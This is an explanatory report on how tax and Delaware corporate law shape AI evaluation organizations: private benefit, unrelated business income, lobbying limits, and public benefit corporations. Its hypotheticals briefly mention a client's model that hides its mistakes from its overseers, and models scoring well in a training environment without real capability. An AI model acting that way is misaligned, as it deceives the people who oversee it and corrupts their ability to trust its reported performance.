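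The ruling left the charity's exemption in place, but an evaluator that did mostly confidential work should not expect the same treatment. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202242010* (2022) denied tax exemption to an organization that planned to run a grain-processing facility where private companies could try out new products, partly because the companies could keep their test results secret.

Private benefit is also more serious here than in the published evaluation. Only the developer receives the transcripts, which it can use to fix its product before launch. The public may get a safer model, but the steel auditor made a similar argument about safer bridges. Paying tax on the fee would not solve this, because a charity can pay all the tax it owes and still serve private interests too much. The evaluator could insist on publishing the main results, or move the work into a taxable subsidiary.

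**The training environment** has the weakest claim to a public purpose, because the developer is buying a tool to improve its model rather than information about what the model can do. The IRS guide cites *Rev. Rul. 65-1* (1965) as a case of private benefit from researching new machinery for particular commercial operations, and a training environment is the software equivalent. The sale could also damage the evaluator's own research, since a model trained in an environment may score well there without being more capable elsewhere. The evaluator would have a better argument if the environment trained models to behave safely and was available to everyone on the same terms.

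The fee for the training environment might be tax-free even though the environment's public purpose is weak. Royalties do not count as unrelated business income, and the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-297* (1976) applied this exclusion to a charity's income from licensing patents. An evaluator that licensed a finished environment could try to argue that its fee is a royalty. That argument would be weaker if its engineers also installed, maintained and customized the environment, since the developer would then be paying for services. Even if the fee did qualify as a royalty, that would not reduce the private benefit.

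### Free and underpriced testing

An evaluator that charges developers nothing can still give them a private benefit, because free work can count as one. Megosh and colleagues illustrate this with Rev. Rul. 76-206, in which a group of enthusiasts wanted to keep a for-profit radio station broadcasting classical music. They found sponsors for the station, sold subscriptions to its program guide, and handed out pamphlets and bumper stickers. The station did not control the group and received no money directly from it. The IRS still refused to exempt the group because its work increased the station's revenue, and Megosh and colleagues point out that the station would otherwise have had to buy these services.

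AI developers can already buy red teaming from commercial firms, so a free private test saves them money. Suppose a test costs the evaluator $440,000 to run, and a commercial firm would charge $600,000 for it:

- If the evaluator does the test for free, its donors pay $440,000 and the developer saves $600,000.
- If it charges its costs, donors pay nothing, but the developer still saves $160,000.
- If it charges $600,000, the developer gets no discount, but the evaluator looks more like any other testing firm.

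No price makes a private test clearly safe under the private benefit rules. Even at a fair price, the developer receives a service that the public does not, and charging less also subsidizes the developer.

It helps much more if the public gets something substantial from the same work. METR gave companies private reports alongside its public Frontier Risk Report. These are much easier to defend as a by-product of the public report than they would be alone, especially since METR says the companies had no editorial control over the public report.

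### How much tax the evaluator would owe

A charity's income is taxable under the Treasury Regulations' *Definition of unrelated trade or business* if it comes from a business that the charity regularly carries on and that is not substantially related to its exempt purpose, even if the charity needs the money or spends it well. The evaluator would still owe the tax if it spent all its profit from confidential tests on public reports.

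Suppose all $3 million of the evaluator's fees come from confidential tests that count as unrelated business, and the tests cost $2.2 million to run. *Internal Revenue Code § 512* lets the evaluator deduct the costs directly connected with the business, plus a flat $1,000. That leaves $799,000 of taxable income. At the corporate rate of 21%, the tax is $167,790, or about 5.6% of the fees. The evaluator keeps $632,210 of its $800,000 profit.

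The tax bill depends heavily on how the evaluator divides its work. If $1 million of the fees were for published evaluations that furthered its exempt purpose, only the other $2 million would be unrelated income. Assuming costs fell in proportion, the tax would be $111,790.

A charity with more than one unrelated business must work out the income from each separately, so it cannot use a loss in one to reduce the taxable profit in another, as an ordinary company could. If the confidential tests made $1 million and the evaluator's monitoring tool, as a separate business, lost $200,000, the combined profit would still be $800,000, but the tax would rise to $209,790.

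| Source of the fees or profit | Taxable income | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million in confidential tests, costing $2.2 million | $799,000 | $167,790 |
| $1 million in published evaluations and $2 million in confidential tests, with the same profit margin | $532,333 | $111,790 |
| Tests that make $1 million and a separate monitoring business that loses $200,000 | $999,000 | $209,790 |

The evaluator also has to decide which costs belong to the taxable work. If the same researchers run confidential tests and write public reports, it can deduct only the part of their pay connected with the tests. It needs reasonable records of their time, especially since every extra $100,000 of costs it assigns to the taxable work cuts its tax by $21,000.

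### When research income is tax-free

Section 512(b) excludes three kinds of research income from the tax. The exclusions are worded broadly in places, but they do not fit the hypothetical evaluator very well.

The government exclusion covers research for the US government, a state, or one of its political subdivisions. It leaves out foreign governments, as does the matching rule for exemption, but income from them can still be untaxed if the work itself furthers the charity's exempt purpose. Government research can also support an exemption. In *Rev. Rul. 65-60* (1965), the IRS accepted as exempt a social science organization that did research for government agencies and shared its results through seminars, lectures and free publications.

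Colleges, universities and hospitals get a broader exclusion, which covers research they perform for anyone. A university laboratory could therefore do confidential research for an AI developer without owing this tax, while an independent charity might owe it for the same work.

An independent evaluator is most likely to want the exclusion for organizations that primarily carry on "fundamental research" and make the results freely available to the public. Baylor University's *400.8 Research* (2022), a guide for the university's staff, contrasts fundamental research with applied research. Studying why models learn to deceive people might be fundamental, while checking whether one developer's new model can break into a computer network is more likely to be applied.

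This exclusion depends on what the organization mainly does, not on each contract. An evaluator that qualifies can exclude income from research for any customer, and the rule's wording appears to cover private projects. RSM's *Chairman's mark contains exempt organization tax proposals* describes a 2025 House proposal to limit the exclusion to income from research that is itself freely available. Congress left the change out of the final tax act.

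Baylor University notes that routine commercial work does not count as research under any of the exclusions, so rerunning a standard set of tests on each new model might not qualify, even at a university. The hypothetical evaluator spends most of its grant money on risk assessments, which look more applied than fundamental, so it should budget for tax on its fees for confidential work.

### What METR and Transluce chose

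The same tax rules apply to METR and Transluce, but they have very different policies on money from developers.

According to METR's *Why donate*, METR does not accept money from frontier AI companies or their employees, including gifts made at the employees' direction. In an earlier fundraising post, METR was open to gifts from these employees, provided that the gifts did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

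The free model access that METR does accept can be worth a lot. METR (2026) reported that in March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and, in three weeks, used about $600,000 of credits that a developer had given it. That is as much as each of the invented evaluator's five customers pays in a year. In the older post, METR acknowledged that free model access gives it a conflicting incentive.

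Transluce allows developers to pay for evaluations, but it had not done any paid evaluations when it updated its policy on November 3, 2026. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations, and none of its revenue came directly from the companies.

Together these gifts made up 38% of Transluce's revenue, almost exactly the share that the hypothetical evaluator gets from developers' fees. Tax law treats gifts and fees very differently. An unrestricted gift is not business income, because it does not buy the donor's employer a test. Some critics still object to ties between evaluators and donors.

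The table separates the legal rules from each organization's choices.

| Kind of support | What tax law requires | METR's choice | Transluce's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' payments for evaluations | Allowed if private benefit is incidental; profit from unrelated work is taxable | Accepts none | Allows them, but says which evaluations developers paid for |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Allowed | Refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies | Accepts them and publishes their share of revenue |
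| Free model access or computing credits | Allowed | Accepts them | Accepts them and discloses them in the research that uses them |

Transluce has other rules that tax law does not impose. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and it bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest. It also requires developers to disclose that they paid for an evaluation, including when they use the evaluation to satisfy a regulator.

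Following these disclosure rules would not be enough to satisfy the IRS, however. If Transluce disclosed that a developer had paid for an evaluation but kept the results secret at the developer's request, it would comply with its own policy on disclosing payment, but under the 1976 ruling the fee would still be income from an unrelated business.

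## Lobbying and political activity: what each form may do

The hypothetical evaluator's staff know a lot about risks that lawmakers want to reduce, and some staff would like to lobby for a law requiring outside tests of frontier models. A company could spend as much as it liked on lobbying. A charity can lobby too, but it can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much.

AI evaluation organizations had several California measures to lobby on in 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers two laws from September: SB 813, under which independent verification organizations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, describes the Assure Act, proposed in December. The California Assembly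 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that SB 53, the state's 2025 bill on frontier AI, lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030 as a concession to opponents of compulsory audits.

### What counts as lobbying

For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the detailed definitions in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*.

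Direct lobbying means giving a view on specific legislation to a legislator, a legislator's staff or an official who helps shape the legislation. Grassroots lobbying means trying to influence legislation through the public. A message counts as grassroots lobbying only if it takes a view on specific legislation and encourages people to act, for example by asking them to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's phone number, supplying a petition or naming undecided legislators.

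A charity can therefore tell the public that a pending bill is excellent and that the legislature should pass it, and this is usually not lobbying if the message contains no call to action. A stricter rule applies to paid advertisements in the two weeks before a vote on a well-known bill. With a ballot measure, the voters are the legislators, so asking them to vote yes is direct lobbying.

Legislation includes bills, resolutions, ballot measures and Senate votes on nominations, but not rules made by agencies. An evaluator could therefore ask a federal agency to use its existing powers to require outside testing, however often it liked, without lobbying, but asking the same officials to help get a testing bill through Congress would be lobbying.

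One example in the regulation is similar to the case of an evaluator that writes testing standards. An organization publishes a safety code for electrical wiring, electricians use it widely, and some states later make it law. The cost of researching and publishing the code is not a lobbying expense, because the code's main purpose was safety, but any money spent persuading legislators to adopt it is a lobbying expense.

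### How much a charity may spend

By default, lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out there is remarkably little guidance on what this means. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including the time that volunteers spend. A charity can lose its exemption for lobbying too much in a single year.

In 1976, Congress responded to complaints about this vagueness by adding section 501(h), which lets most public charities choose a spending limit instead. A charity makes this choice by filing the short Form 5768 at any time during the tax year, and the choice stays in force until the charity revokes it. The definitions above then apply, and only spending counts toward the limit, so unpaid volunteers' time does not.

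The limit depends on "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly what the charity spends on its charitable work, including administration and lobbying. If the hypothetical evaluator's whole $8 million budget qualifies, the formula in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* gives it $550,000 a year:

| Exempt-purpose spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
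| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $6.5 million | 5% | $325,000 |
| Total: $8 million | | $550,000 |

The evaluator could spend up to $550,000 on lobbying. All of it could go on direct lobbying, but no more than a quarter, or $137,500, may go on grassroots lobbying.

The limit stops growing at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity that spends $50 million a year can therefore spend only 2% of its budget on lobbying, compared with almost 7% for the invented evaluator. A very large charity might prefer the vague test for this reason, but it would give up a certain limit for a higher one that it might not get.

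The evaluator's limit may be lower than $550,000. If it spends $2.2 million of its budget on confidential tests that count as unrelated business, that money probably does not serve an exempt purpose. The base would then drop to about $5.8 million and the limit to about $440,000. Spending on testing for public safety does not count toward the base either.

The penalties for exceeding these limits are fairly mild. Suppose the evaluator has the full $550,000 limit and spends $650,000 on lobbying, including $200,000 on grassroots lobbying. It is $100,000 over the total limit and $62,500 over the grassroots limit, and it owes a 25% tax on only the larger excess, or $25,000.

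The evaluator would lose its exemption only if its spending exceeded 150% of the combined limits, normally measured over four years, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying or grass roots expenditures normally in excess of ceiling amount*. With a steady budget, the four-year threshold is $3.3 million for all lobbying and $825,000 for grassroots lobbying. The evaluator could repeat the same overspending four years running, pay $25,000 each time, and stay exempt.

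Without the election, an evaluator that spent the same $650,000 on lobbying could lose its exemption after a single year. If it did, it would also owe a 5% tax on all its lobbying spending that year, or $32,500, and managers who had approved the spending knowing it would likely end the exemption could owe another $32,500 between them. An evaluator of this size that plans to lobby has little reason not to file the election form.

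### Three useful exceptions

The exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research matters most to evaluators, because it covers much of what they publish. "Nonpartisan" here mainly means that a report presents the facts as fully and fairly as educational work must, and has little to do with political parties. The evaluator may still conclude that Congress should pass a particular bill, and may even name the undecided senators, but can't ask readers to write to them. The evaluator also has to make the report available to more than one side of the debate.

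A report can lose this protection later. If the evaluator prepares a report mainly for a lobbying campaign and then mails it with a letter urging people to contact their legislators, the report's costs from the previous six months can count as grassroots spending. For an evaluation that cost $440,000, this would be more than three times the grassroots limit. The evaluator can avoid the problem by first distributing the report widely without the appeal, as it would any other research.

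The second exception is for technical advice. If a legislative committee asks in writing for help, the answer is not lobbying, even if it is one-sided. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) requires the request to come in the name of the committee or another governmental body, and the answer to be available to all its members. A letter from one senator or a phone call from the senator's staff does not qualify. The evaluator may give opinions if the committee asked for them or if they relate directly to what it asked for.

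A charity may also defend itself by talking to legislators about decisions that might affect its existence, powers and duties, tax exemption or the deductibility of gifts to it. Alliance for Justice's *The Self-Defense Exception to Lobbying* (2026) warns that the IRS interprets this exception narrowly and that it never covers appeals to the public.

The self-defense exception does not cover lobbying for more work. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation that had done contract research for a state asks legislators to keep funding the program. This is ordinary lobbying, because the decision affects only the scope of the foundation's future activities. Lobbying for a bill that made developers buy audits would probably be treated the same way. An evaluator would have a better argument for the exception if a bill imposed new duties on auditors themselves, such as registering with the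 state.

### Four hard cases

Marius Hobbhahn, the CEO of Apollo Research, testified to the US Senate about AI scheming and proposed four steps. If the head of a charity did the same, whether the testimony counted as lobbying could depend on the wording of the invitation. Testimony that answers a committee's written request is technical advice. Uninvited testimony that takes a position on a pending bill is direct lobbying, unless it is balanced enough to count as nonpartisan analysis. News coverage of the testimony does not make it grassroots lobbying.

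**A comment on an agency's proposed rule** is not lobbying, however strongly worded or detailed. The regulation gives the example of an organization that sends an agency a full set of suggested rules for licensing day care a week after the licensing law passes. A charity may even ask a member of Congress to write to the agency on its behalf.

Suppose the evaluator publishes a post saying that California should pass the Assure Act, an AI audit bill. That alone is not lobbying, but adding "call your state senator" makes the post grassroots lobbying, even if it also contains careful analysis. Listing the undecided members of the relevant committee also counts as encouraging action, but the research exception can still protect a full and fair analysis that includes the list.

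The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks frontier developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. This is not lobbying, because the request is to companies rather than a legislature. The letter says that such conditions should be increasingly "codified", but it does not refer to a specific bill or proposal. A version asking Congress to enact the same conditions would be lobbying.

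### Elections

Charities may do a limited amount of lobbying, but they may not support or oppose candidates for public office at all. The ban covers published statements as well as money. An evaluator can criticize a senator's vote against an audit bill, but it risks its tax exemption if it adds that voters should remember the vote in November. Its staff may say so as private individuals, on their own time and without using the organization's name or money.

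### Affiliates and foundation grants

A charity that wants to lobby beyond its limit can set up a separate organization under section 501(c)(4), which covers social welfare groups. This organization pays no income tax on donations, but its donors cannot deduct them. It may lobby without a spending limit in support of its purpose, and it may do some campaign work if this is not its primary activity.

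The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a separate lobbying arm. The arm's senior policy counsel said it existed partly because State Senator Scott Wiener had contacted the center, which wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work" (Gorrell, 2024, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*).

The charity and its affiliate need separate accounts, and the affiliate has to pay its share of the cost of any shared staff or offices. Money the charity gives the affiliate for lobbying counts toward the charity's own limit. Setting up a second charity instead would not help much, because charities share one limit if one controls the other's decisions on legislation.

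Donors to 501(c)(4) groups can also stay relatively anonymous. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* suggests this is one reason for the groups' growing role in campaigns. Donor anonymity should worry an evaluator more than it would most charities, since outsiders could reasonably wonder whether an anonymous donor was a developer. The evaluator can publish the names of its affiliate's donors even when the law does not require it.

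Private foundation grants restrict a charity's lobbying less than many charities think. A foundation pays a tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, meaning that there is a written or spoken agreement to use the money that way. A general grant without such an agreement does not trigger this tax, even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying* (2024) calls a clause forbidding all lobbying "unnecessarily restrictive".

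A foundation can safely fund a particular project up to the amount of the project's non-lobbying budget. If the evaluator plans a $1 million study and budgets $100,000 of it for lobbying, one foundation can safely give up to $900,000. If it gave the full $1 million, it would owe tax on the last $100,000. The foundation may rely on the evaluator's budget unless it has reason to doubt it, for example because the evaluator spent far more on lobbying than planned the year before.

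All of this assumes the evaluator is a public charity. If it fails the public support test and becomes a private foundation, its own lobbying is taxable from the first dollar, although it can still use the three exceptions.

### What companies may do

PBCs and ordinary companies face no such spending limits, and they need not separate analysis from advocacy. They can also take part in politics within the limits of election law. Their main tax disadvantage is that they cannot deduct lobbying as a business expense, because section 162(e) of the tax code disallows it. A profitable company taxed at 21% that spends $550,000 on lobbying therefore pays $115,500 more in tax than it would with the deduction. A startup with no profits would see little effect, at least at first.

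Apollo had already become a PBC when it announced a Washington office, due to open in June 2026. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) attributed the new office to growing interest from the US government. Apollo planned to use the office to explain risks such as scheming and to help develop policy, particularly on government procurement and national security.

Much of this work would not count toward a charity's lobbying limit. Advising an executive agency on what to buy is not lobbying, and neither is briefing Congress on a broad problem without discussing the merits of a specific proposal. As a PBC, Apollo has more freedom to support a bill, and its staff don't have to track which meetings count toward a limit.

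### Lobbying for your own market

An evaluator that lobbies for compulsory testing is asking the government to create customers for it. If a law made ten more companies buy a $600,000 test and the hypothetical evaluator won half of them as clients, $550,000 of lobbying would have helped double its fees to $6 million a year. The lobbying rules do not address this conflict of interest, although private benefit could become an issue if a charity lobbied for a law that enriched its director's company.

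A dispute of this kind arose in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that would have required audits. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had played a large part in drafting the bill and was also a founder of Gray Swan. Gorrell argued that Gray Swan's tools seemed well suited to supply the auditing data the bill would require.

Gray Swan (2024) replied that it had no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". A sympathetic account, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, valued the AI company equity he gave away at about $20 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just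 became an advisor to Scale AI*).

Giving up the shares almost entirely removed Hendrycks's personal interest. The company's promise is a weaker safeguard, because a later board could change its mind about compliance work, and a law that made developers take security more seriously might bring in business anyway. Apollo has a similar incentive because it sells a monitor for coding agents. It could gain if the government required monitoring in the systems that agencies buy, even if Apollo never asked for the rule.

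A charity has no shareholders, but much of the conflict of interest remains because its staff also want it to grow. Evaluators should still be heard, because few other people know as much about what the tests can and cannot detect. Each time the hypothetical evaluator supports an audit bill, it could tell lawmakers how much developers pay it now and how much more it might earn if the bill passed.

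## Choosing a company form: public benefit corporation or ordinary startup

A company avoids most of the limits that tax law puts on charities. It can keep its test results secret, work for a single developer and lobby as much as it can afford. But it pays tax on its profit, and its directors owe duties to shareholders who may care only about money. Its founders must choose between a public benefit corporation (PBC) and an ordinary company.

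A PBC is not tax-exempt. IncNow's *What Is a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation?* (2020) explains that PBCs are for-profit corporations and do not qualify under section 501(c)(3). The name can mislead people, especially in California, where many charities are "nonprofit public benefit corporations". A PBC is also different from a "B Corp", which is a business of any legal form that the nonprofit B Lab has certified against its social and environmental standards, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), an annual review from New York University's law school.

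### What the statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the rules in sections 361 to 368. A PBC follows ordinary Delaware company law except where these sections change it.

Under section 362, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect (or a reduced negative effect) on someone or something other than the shareholders as shareholders. Scientific, educational and technological effects all count, so an evaluator should easily find one that fits. The charter's heading must also state that the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC). If the company's name includes neither the full phrase nor "PBC", the company must generally tell anyone who buys new shares that it is one. It has no such duty to customers, so "Inc." in a contract is weak evidence that the company is an ordinary corporation.

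Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's named public benefit, but it does not rank or weight them. Directors meet their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the PBC does not by itself make a director's decision self-interested.

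Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must give the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide, notes that nobody has to audit the report, and that a PBC formed on March 1, 2025 must deliver its first one by March 1, 2027. Apollo, which became a PBC in January 2026, would therefore owe its first report by January 2028.

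By default, the public has no right to see the report. The charter or bylaws can require more, such as reporting every year, publishing the report or using an outside standard.

### Who can sue

The intended beneficiaries of a PBC cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. If an evaluator's charter promised to warn the public about dangerous models and the board withheld a warning, members of the public would have no claim under the PBC statute.

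Most small shareholders cannot sue either. Section 367 requires the people suing to own together at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares, which is 200,000 shares in a company with 10 million. An engineer with 50,000 shares would need colleagues or investors to join the suit, and unexercised stock options would not count. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%, so 0.2% of the shares would be enough in a listed company worth $1 billion.

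Shareholders who get that far must still show that the directors had a conflict of interest, were uninformed, or made a decision no sensible person would approve. Even if they win, they may not get damages from the directors. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when the directors had no conflict of interest, so the company can shield them from damages. According to Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, there is no reported Delaware suit to enforce a PBC's mission.

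State attorneys general are an unlikely substitute. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won promises from OpenAI, but a charity controlled that company, and the Grunin Center thinks its size and visibility also explain their attention. A small PBC that drifts from its mission will probably not get the same scrutiny.

### Entering and leaving the form

A company can now become a PBC, or stop being one, if its board proposes a change to the charter and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it.

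Changing form was harder before Delaware amended the statute in 2020. It took a two-thirds vote, and the original law gave shareholders who objected to becoming a PBC a right to appraisal, so they could have a court value their shares and make the company pay them that amount. The 2020 amendments removed the two-thirds requirement and the appraisal right. They also made the protection from bad-faith claims automatic, whereas previously a company had to put it in its charter.

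The change made it easier for an existing company to adopt or drop a mission. Suppose an evaluator's founders keep 40% of the votes and investors hold the rest. The founders alone could have stopped the company from giving up its public benefit status under the old rule, but under the new one the investors could outvote them by voting together, unless the charter set a higher threshold or gave the founders a veto.

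Section 363 still bars a nonprofit corporation without shares from merging with a PBC, so a charity cannot become a PBC by merging into one.

### What an ordinary company's directors owe

On the usual reading of Delaware law, the directors of an ordinary company may help employees, customers or the public only as a way of making shareholders richer in the long run. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this limit to Craigslist, a classified advertising website that gave away most of its services. Craigslist's two controlling shareholders, who were also directors, set up a defensive plan to limit the influence of eBay, a minority shareholder, and argued that they were protecting the site's culture of community service. The court struck down the plan because directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that openly rejected making money for shareholders,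 though it did not object to the free advertisements.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the same court rejected another argument for considering the public. A shareholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. The court held that directors of an ordinary company serve shareholders as investors in that particular company. The board of an evaluator organized as an ordinary company therefore could not justify an unprofitable warning on the ground that an AI disaster would ruin its shareholders' other investments. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (2025) examines what the decision means for founders choosing a legal form.

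In practice, directors of ordinary companies have much more freedom than these cases suggest. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Weiss explains that to overcome this presumption, shareholders would have to show something like an intent to harm the company or an utterly irrational decision. Venture investors rarely sue founders, because they would lose future deals if they became known for it. Weiss concludes that fear of greedy shareholders is a poor reason to avoid the ordinary form.

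Directors have less of this freedom when the company is for sale. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 *Revlon* decision, a board that decides to sell for cash must generally seek the best price, because shareholders who are bought out won't benefit if a good deed helps the company in the long term.

Unlike other directors, a PBC's directors may knowingly leave shareholders worse off, even in the long run, for the sake of the company's named public benefit or the people it affects.

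### Publishing a finding that costs a client

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator is now a company, and its largest client pays $1 million of its $3 million in fees. At the profit margin used earlier, that client brings in about $267,000 a year in profit. The evaluator discovers that the client's new model hides its mistakes from the people overseeing it. The contract allows publication, but the client says it will leave if the evaluator publishes the finding.

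An ordinary company's board could publish bad test results if it believed that a reputation for candor would bring in more business than publishing them would lose. An evaluator's board could easily make this case, since a test result is worth little if people suspect that clients can suppress the bad ones. A court would almost certainly accept the board's judgment.

The argument is weaker if nobody else would ever learn about the finding. Suppose the directors expect the loss to be permanent and record in their minutes that they are publishing anyway because the public ought to know. In an ordinary company, those minutes would be the best evidence against the directors. A PBC's directors could safely write the same minutes, provided they had considered the cost to shareholders.

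The choice of form would matter more in a sale. If a developer offered $50 million in cash for the evaluator and a buyer committed to publishing the evaluator's results offered $45 million, an ordinary board would generally have to take the higher offer. A PBC's board could probably take the lower one because section 365 makes no exception for sales, but this is less certain given the lack of case law.

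| Decision | Ordinary company's directors | PBC's directors |
|---|---|---|
| Publish because candor should win more business | Allowed | Allowed |
| Publish while expecting a permanent loss to shareholders | Not allowed, but hard to challenge unless they admit it | Allowed |
| Shelve the finding to keep the client | Allowed, if no contract or other law requires disclosure | Allowed on the same condition, if they weigh the public benefit too |
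| Sell for cash to a lower bidder that will keep publishing | Generally not allowed | Probably allowed |

The third row matters most to anyone relying on the evaluator. The PBC form allows directors to publish the finding but does not require them to. A board that withheld it could say it had weighed the public benefit against the shareholders' money and its employees' jobs, and the statute would protect that decision almost as well as a decision to publish.

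The protection covers only disinterested directors, so a director who also worked for the client could not rely on it. A founder who owned 30% of the evaluator probably could, even though losing the client would cost the founder more than anyone else.

### A vague clause and a specific one

The wording of the public benefit affects how much discretion the board has. An evaluator's charter might say the company exists "to promote the safe development of AI for the benefit of humanity". Anthropic's stated benefit, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, is similarly broad. Under such a clause, the evaluator's directors could argue that shelving a finding served the mission because it kept them on good terms with a developer whose models they wanted to test again. The company could even start building frontier models without changing its charter.

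A more useful clause would describe the work:

> The corporation's public benefit purpose is to test advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behavior, independently of the companies that build them, and to publish the methods and significant results promptly, withholding only details that could help someone cause serious harm.

Shelving the finding plainly conflicts with this version. The board could still decide that the shareholders' interests outweighed the mission, but it could no longer claim that shelving the finding served the mission. The specific clause would also improve the report to shareholders. The board would have to set objectives for testing and publishing, so it would naturally report how many tests it finished, how many results it published and why it held back the rest. Under the vague clause, it could instead set a target for conference talks and report that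 it had met that target.

Specific wording has drawbacks. A promise of independence might rule out an investment from a developer, and a clause that covered only today's chatbots would soon be out of date. Founders should therefore be specific about independence and publication but leave the choice of systems and methods open.

A broad public benefit purpose can do little to constrain a PBC's decisions. In 2026, the US Department of War offered Anthropic and OpenAI, both PBCs, substantially similar contracts giving it wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused over protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while OpenAI signed a version with an added restriction. The Grunin Center thinks OpenAI could fit the deal within its published principles and that the PBC form did not constrain the company here. It concludes that the form's effectiveness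 depends heavily on how each company drafts its charter.

### Do PBCs file their reports?

*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) has the best-known count of benefit reports, though it is old and does not cover Delaware. In July 2014, Murray looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations (the equivalent form in other states) formed by 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Of these, 23 were no longer active, and only 8 of the remaining 100 had a report.

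Murray had expected between 30% and 60% of the companies to comply. He searched the websites of the 76 that had them and tried to contact the other 24. Two replied, and both admitted that they had not written a report. Excluding the 22 that never replied would raise the compliance rate only to about 10%. Many of these companies were young and small, and some may barely have been operating, but the law did not exempt them.

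Those states required yearly reports that anyone could read. Delaware's rule is looser and makes a similar count much harder, because PBCs there can send their reports to shareholders alone. The Grunin Center could not find a public list of Delaware PBCs. It verified close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records in 13 other jurisdictions. More than 3,000 were in Colorado, where only about 1,000 appeared to be in good standing in April 2026.

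A promise to publish does not guarantee a useful report either. OpenAI agreed with the two attorneys general that its PBC would publish a report on its mission at least once a year, but the Grunin Center points out that the agreement specifies neither what to measure nor an outside benchmark. An evaluator that asks developers for evidence should hold itself to a higher standard. It could easily do so by writing yearly public reports and a few fixed measures into its charter.

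### Do investors avoid PBCs?

Venture investors fund PBCs, including investors with no special interest in social causes. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2020) studied 295 Delaware PBCs that raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds between 2013 and 2019. Conventional firms such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz were among the largest backers.

PBCs were still a tiny part of the market, which had more than 50,000 venture investments over the same period. Their median round was also smaller, at $1 million compared with $2.6 million for other companies backed by the same investors. The gap remained after Dorff and colleagues controlled for the company's age, its industry, the year and the number of earlier rounds. They found no significant difference in the stage at which investors backed the two groups, though they had expected PBCs to receive investment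 earlier, which might have explained the smaller sums.

The smaller rounds do not prove that the legal form put investors off. Founders who choose to form a PBC may have less profitable ideas or want less money. Dorff and colleagues suspected that investors treated PBC status as secondary and tolerated it when they liked the business.

More recent evidence is more favorable. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) used data on all Delaware PBCs and found that they raised venture funding at twice the rate of traditional corporations, partly because some investors wanted social benefits as well as profit. Investment in PBCs rose when venture firms raised funds with a social purpose and fell after states adopted policies against investing on environmental and social grounds.

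The two studies are compatible, because a PBC could be more likely than an ordinary company to raise money and still raise less of it. Neither is about AI evaluators, but together they suggest that founders need not give up the PBC form just to attract investors. Weiss also notes that a PBC is still a corporation, so it fits investors' standard documents far better than a limited liability company, a more flexible form that many small businesses use.

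### What a company can offer that a charity cannot

Becoming a company would barely change the hypothetical evaluator's tax on confidential tests. As a charity, it would owe $167,790 on its $800,000 profit from unrelated business. As a PBC or an ordinary company, it would owe 21% of the full $800,000, or $168,000. Unlike a charity, a company could also deduct any loss on the monitoring tool from its profit on the tests.

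The bigger loss would be in grants. Donors cannot deduct gifts to a company, even a PBC. A private foundation can still pay a company for charitable work, but it must supervise how the company spends the money. The evaluator would risk losing $5 million a year to gain access to investors.

Profit paid out as dividends is taxed twice. If the evaluator made $500,000 and paid out everything left after the 21% corporate tax, shareholders would receive $395,000. If they then paid 20% tax on the dividend, they would keep $316,000. But startups seldom pay dividends, and their shareholders mostly hope to make money by selling their shares.

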